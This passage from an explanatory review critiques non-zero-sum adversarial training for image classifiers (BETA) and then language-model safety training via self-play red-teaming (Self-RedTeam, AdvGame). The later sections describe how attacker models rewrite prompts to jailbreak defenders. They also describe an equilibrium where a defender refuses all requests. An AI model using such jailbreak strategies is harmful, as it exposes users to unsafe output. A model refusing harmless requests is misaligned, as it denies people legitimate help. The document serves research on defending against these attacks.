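Some defences leave adversarial examples in place but make gradients too small or too misleading for a gradient-based attack to find them, which is called gradient masking. The nine networks in Robey and colleagues' comparison all use adversarial training, which normally leaves gradients usable, so the comparison doesn't test BETA on the cases that Square Attack is included to catch.

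The clearest example in Croce and Hein's tests is a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its clean accuracy was 79.3 per cent. APGD-CE lowered this to 40.0 per cent and APGD-T to 32.3 per cent, while FAB-T did not lower it. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it to 20.4 per cent, and the four attacks together lowered it to 18.5 per cent. RobustBench now lists 7.4 per cent, after 30 restarts of Square Attack. Square Attack was also the strongest of the four, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks.

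BETA's results on such defences would probably be closer to APGD-T's than to APGD-CE's. Across Croce and Hein's deterministic networks, APGD-T was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, while APGD-CE was up to 89 points behind. But BETA uses the plain margin, which in their untargeted tests was up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss on individual networks and never more than 5 points better. A tester who replaced AutoAttack with BETA would lose the protection of the DLR loss as well as the gradient-free attack.

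AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness by a wide margin. It gives a robust accuracy of 75.28 per cent for a CIFAR-10 network that uses MeanSparse, an operation that removes small variations in the network's internal features, which would put the network at the top of the leaderboard. An APGD attack that computed gradients through a smooth approximation of the operation lowered this to 73.10 per cent, below the current leader's 73.71. The same method lowered the estimate for a CIFAR-100 network with MeanSparse from 44.78 to 42.25 per cent. For a defence based on differential equations, combining AutoAttack with perturbations computed on the network the defence was built from lowered the estimate from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent. This drop of 7.08 percentage points is about 40 times as large as the biggest gap between BETA and AutoAttack on the nine networks.

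## How have reviewers and other researchers received the proposal?

The proposal won a workshop prize within weeks of its release. Reviewers at one leading conference then disagreed about it, and it later appeared at another. Reviewers generally liked giving the attacker and defender different objectives, but most wanted more evidence that this helps. Researchers have since had a similar dispute over zero-sum games in safety training for language models, though two papers on opposite sides of it do not cite the 2023 proposal.

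### Publication

Robey and colleagues posted their paper on 19 June 2023 and gave a talk on it that July at a workshop on adversarial machine learning at the ICML conference. The paper won the workshop's best paper award, which EPFL, the Swiss university where Latorre and Cevher worked, announced in *Best paper award for LIONS @ AdvML-Frontiers'23* (2023).

Robey and colleagues also submitted the paper to NeurIPS, another of the field's main conferences. It did not appear there, so either NeurIPS rejected it or they withdrew it. ICLR accepted it for 2024, and they presented it as a poster, the usual format at that conference.

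Between the workshop and ICLR versions, Robey and colleagues changed only punctuation and one word in the abstract. They no longer wrote that their formulation "naturally" yields an algorithm, but they kept the claims that surrogate losses void all guarantees and that BETA sometimes outperforms the best attacks.

### The NeurIPS reviews

*A message to the AC* gives the authors' side of the NeurIPS reviews to the area chair, who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. It quotes the reviewers only where the authors want to answer them. It is also an unfinished draft (one reply refers to "Table XXX"), so the replies the authors posted may differ.

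According to *A message to the AC*, the four scores were 4, 4, 5 and 7. On that year's scale, 4 meant "borderline reject", 5 "borderline accept" and 7 "accept".

| Score | What the reviewer valued | What the reviewer found missing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | an "overlooked limitation" of surrogate losses, and a new understanding of robust overfitting | a clear gain in performance; tests of model size and of more data |
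| 5 | clear writing, and "a new starting point" for studying robustness | computing costs; the strongest rival training methods; error bars |
| 4 | a novel formulation, and results comparable to the best | larger models; other data sets, budgets and norms; tasks besides classification |
| 4 | clear structure, an important topic and a promising approach | technical novelty; guarantees for approximate solutions; running times; more data sets and models |

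Three of the four reviewers asked how much computation the method needs. Robey and colleagues responded with timing comparisons. Both reviewers who had given the paper a 4 acknowledged that the replies addressed some of their concerns, but neither raised the score. In a message to the area chair, Robey and colleagues accused the two of looking for "arbitrary and inconsequential reasons" to reject the paper.

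That accusation seems unfair, because one of the paper's main claims, that BETA-AT eliminates robust overfitting, rested on evidence from one data set and one architecture. The message also tells the chair that all the reviewers highlighted the work's novelty, although one of the draft replies responds to a reviewer who questioned it.

Robey and colleagues were also inconsistent in their replies about performance. They agreed with their most favourable reviewer that the method "doesn't significantly improve performance", and said they had never claimed it did. When a reviewer who had given the paper a 4 made much the same criticism, they replied that it was "not correct", because BETA-AT does much better than its rivals at the last checkpoint. But the same reviewer had noticed that PGD seemed to beat BETA-AT with simple early stopping.

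The published paper includes some of what the reviewers asked for, such as the timings and Example 1, but no training experiments on further data sets or architectures. Robey and colleagues also still write that the usual approach "suffers from a fundamental flaw", although one reviewer had found such strong wording exaggerated.

### The press account and the dissertation

EPFL publicised the work in October 2023, before ICLR had published it. In *Enhancing AI robustness for more secure and reliable systems*, Mitchell (2023) told general readers that the new training method significantly improves the reliability of AI models. Mitchell suggests using it in video filtering, self-driving cars and surveillance, and quotes Cevher as saying the team had found "an initial error and flaw" in the textbook formulation and that correcting it had made AI systems more robust.

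This goes well beyond the experiments, which used small photographs and showed little gain in robustness over competing methods with early stopping. It is also hard to reconcile with the draft replies to reviewers, in which the same team said it was not claiming better absolute performance. Mitchell describes the attack strategy as "continuously adaptive", but ordinary adversarial training is adaptive in the same way.

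Using cross-entropy for the attacker was a questionable choice but not a mathematical mistake. The word "error" better describes the false conclusion that Mądry's group had drawn from Danskin's theorem, a problem that Latorre and Cevher also helped to find that year.

Cevher has also given a seminar at the University of Warwick on the paper by Robey and colleagues. The paper became the third chapter of Robey's dissertation, which went online in September 2025. The chapter repeats the paper's main claims, and its two tables cover the same CIFAR-10 comparisons. The dissertation committee included Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, who were well qualified to judge the chapter because they had written the 2020 paper on robust overfitting with Leslie Rice. However, approving a dissertation does not mean endorsing every claim in it.

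### Use in image classification

BETA has not replaced AutoAttack as the standard test of robustness. Its absence from RobustBench's best-known results is weak evidence of what researchers think of it, because RobustBench credits an attack only if it finds a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack does.

The gaps in the 2026 work on robust overfitting by Lee and Chung and by More and colleagues are more informative. They suggest that the surrogate explanation has not become a standard one, although two examples can't show how many researchers use BETA or BETA-AT elsewhere.

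### A zero-sum game for language models

Language models also undergo adversarial training, with text instead of images. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and users try to get around this with specially worded prompts called jailbreaks. In recent methods, one language model writes these prompts and another learns to answer them safely. Designers must decide whether the two models should have exactly opposite rewards.

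In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) chose a zero-sum game. In their method, Self-RedTeam, a single model acts as the attacker, rewriting a harmful or harmless request, and then as the defender, answering the new version. A separate judge model labels the result, and the attacker loses whatever the defender gains from its answer.

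They chose this form partly because it comes with a guarantee. The judge scores an answer −1 if it is unsafe, 0 if it is a plain refusal, and 0 or more if it is any other safe answer. The attacker chooses prompts to make the average score low, and the defender chooses answers to make it high. The guarantee is a theorem that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe.

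If the defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt at equilibrium, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the average score to −1. But the defender could then do better by refusing everything, which scores 0, so this would not be an equilibrium.

The guarantee covers safety but not usefulness. If no answer to some harmful prompt scores better than a refusal, the game has an equilibrium in which the attacker always sends that prompt and the defender refuses everything, including harmless requests. Liu and colleagues prevent this in training by mixing in harmless requests and penalising the defender for refusing them.

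Liu and colleagues also reward both players for following a set format, and the attacker for keeping the original intent of the request. These extra rewards do not cancel out, so the game they train on is not quite zero-sum. In an appendix, they treat the extra rewards as approximate limits on which strategies are allowed, and write that the theorem then applies "verbatim".

It doesn't, because the limits rule out both strategies used in the proof. The defender can no longer refuse everything, and the attacker must remain able to produce harmless prompts, so it can't send the same harmful prompt every time. The proof looks repairable. An attacker who can still choose freely among harmful prompts would concentrate on those that get unsafe answers, and the defender would gain by refusing just those.

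A more serious limitation, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Their experimental results are still encouraging. On one set of adversarial prompts, Self-RedTeam reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers from 16.9 to 8.0 per cent, while training only the defender on fixed attacks reduced it to 12.2 per cent.

### The case against zero-sum rewards

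Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that games of this kind are "inherently non-zero-sum". If the attacker's reward is the opposite of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They think this makes the attacker's task too easy, and the defender does not become robust.

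In the AdvGame method, the attacker tries to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. The attacker is rewarded if the defender complies with a harmful request or avoids directly answering a harmless one. Gibberish gets no reward because it does neither. The attacker and defender are separate models, and a judge compares pairs of answers instead of scoring each one.

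AdvGame has a unique equilibrium in theory, but Paulus and colleagues do not prove that the defender is always safe there. Their objective penalises the defender for moving too far from the original model. With finite rewards, the best defender therefore still gives every answer the original model might have given, though perhaps very rarely. At their settings, if an unsafe answer's reward is 1 lower than a safe answer's, its probability relative to the safe answer's falls by a factor of about 22,000. Liu and colleagues use a similar penalty in training but leave it out of their theorem.

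The table gives results from Paulus and colleagues for Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. For each of three collections of harmful prompts, it shows the percentage of prompts that drew harmful answers, so lower is better.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with numerical scores (GRPO) | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
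| AdvGame, main version | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Main version, attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Main version, judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| Main version, without averaged weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The main version of AdvGame is much safer than Self-RedTeam on all three, but slightly less helpful. The model complied with 94.4 per cent of harmless prompts that look suspicious, compared with 98.4 per cent after Self-RedTeam.

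But the table is weak evidence that zero-sum rewards are the problem. The GRPO version, the closest to Self-RedTeam, has non-zero-sum rewards and separate models, yet it does only 1.9 points better on HarmBench. The main version, which uses a different learning method and pairwise comparisons, does 10.2 points better than the GRPO version. On WildJailbreak the GRPO version accounts for more than half of the total gain, but even there the effect of the rewards can't be separated from that of using two models.

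The other rows support the same conclusion. AdvGame normally generates its training examples with a running average of the models' recent weights. Without this averaging, it did worse than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, even though its rewards were still non-zero-sum. When the attacker learned only the output format, the HarmBench figure rose by 0.4 points, so a learning opponent contributed little to that result.

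AdvGame also had far more computing power. Its runs could take up to 48 hours on 16 graphics processors, while Liu and colleagues report an average of two to four hours on four processors of the same kind.

The comparison on a second model, Llama3.1-8B, may be unfair to Self-RedTeam, because Paulus and colleagues had to train that version themselves from the public code. Their version complied with 72.8 per cent of the suspicious-looking harmless prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues report 93.6 per cent for theirs. The original model scored almost the same in both papers, so the difference probably comes from the training rather than the test.

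The rationale for AdvGame resembles the one for BETA. In both cases, an attacker that maximises the defender's loss can be rewarded for the wrong outcome. For BETA, that outcome is a high cross-entropy without a misclassification, and for AdvGame it is gibberish without a safety failure. Paulus and colleagues also argue that the two players' real goals differ, as Brückner and Scheffer did for spam filters, but the case for BETA does not include this argument.

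There is no sign that the 2023 paper on non-zero-sum adversarial training influenced either team. Neither cites it, though both cite PAIR, an automated jailbreaking method that Robey, Hassani and Pappas also worked on, and used it to test their models.
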